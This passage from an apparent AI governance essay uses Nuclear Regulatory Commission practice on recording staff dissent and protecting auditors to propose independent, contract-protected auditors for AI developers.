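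A regulator would be more independent than either. The NRC (2026) sent the nuclear company Holtec a "chilling effect" letter after NRC inspectors found a "chilled work environment", meaning that staff were afraid to raise concerns. Legislators can also use records of dissent. In September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur wrote to the NRC asking for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its current reforms, together with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could ask because they knew the agency kept these records. If an AI developer kept no similar records, legislators would have to rely on what the company chose to say about its reviewers.

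Auditors can lose their independence too. NRC commissioners hear some of the appeals, but E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions* quotes one of them, Bradley Crowell, telling Congress that "on any given day, I could be fired". The White House had already removed another commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. A developer's board should therefore choose the auditor itself and sign a contract for at least three years. The auditor should be free to publish a short annual summary that the chief executive cannot edit. If the company ends the contract early, it should have to explain why publicly.
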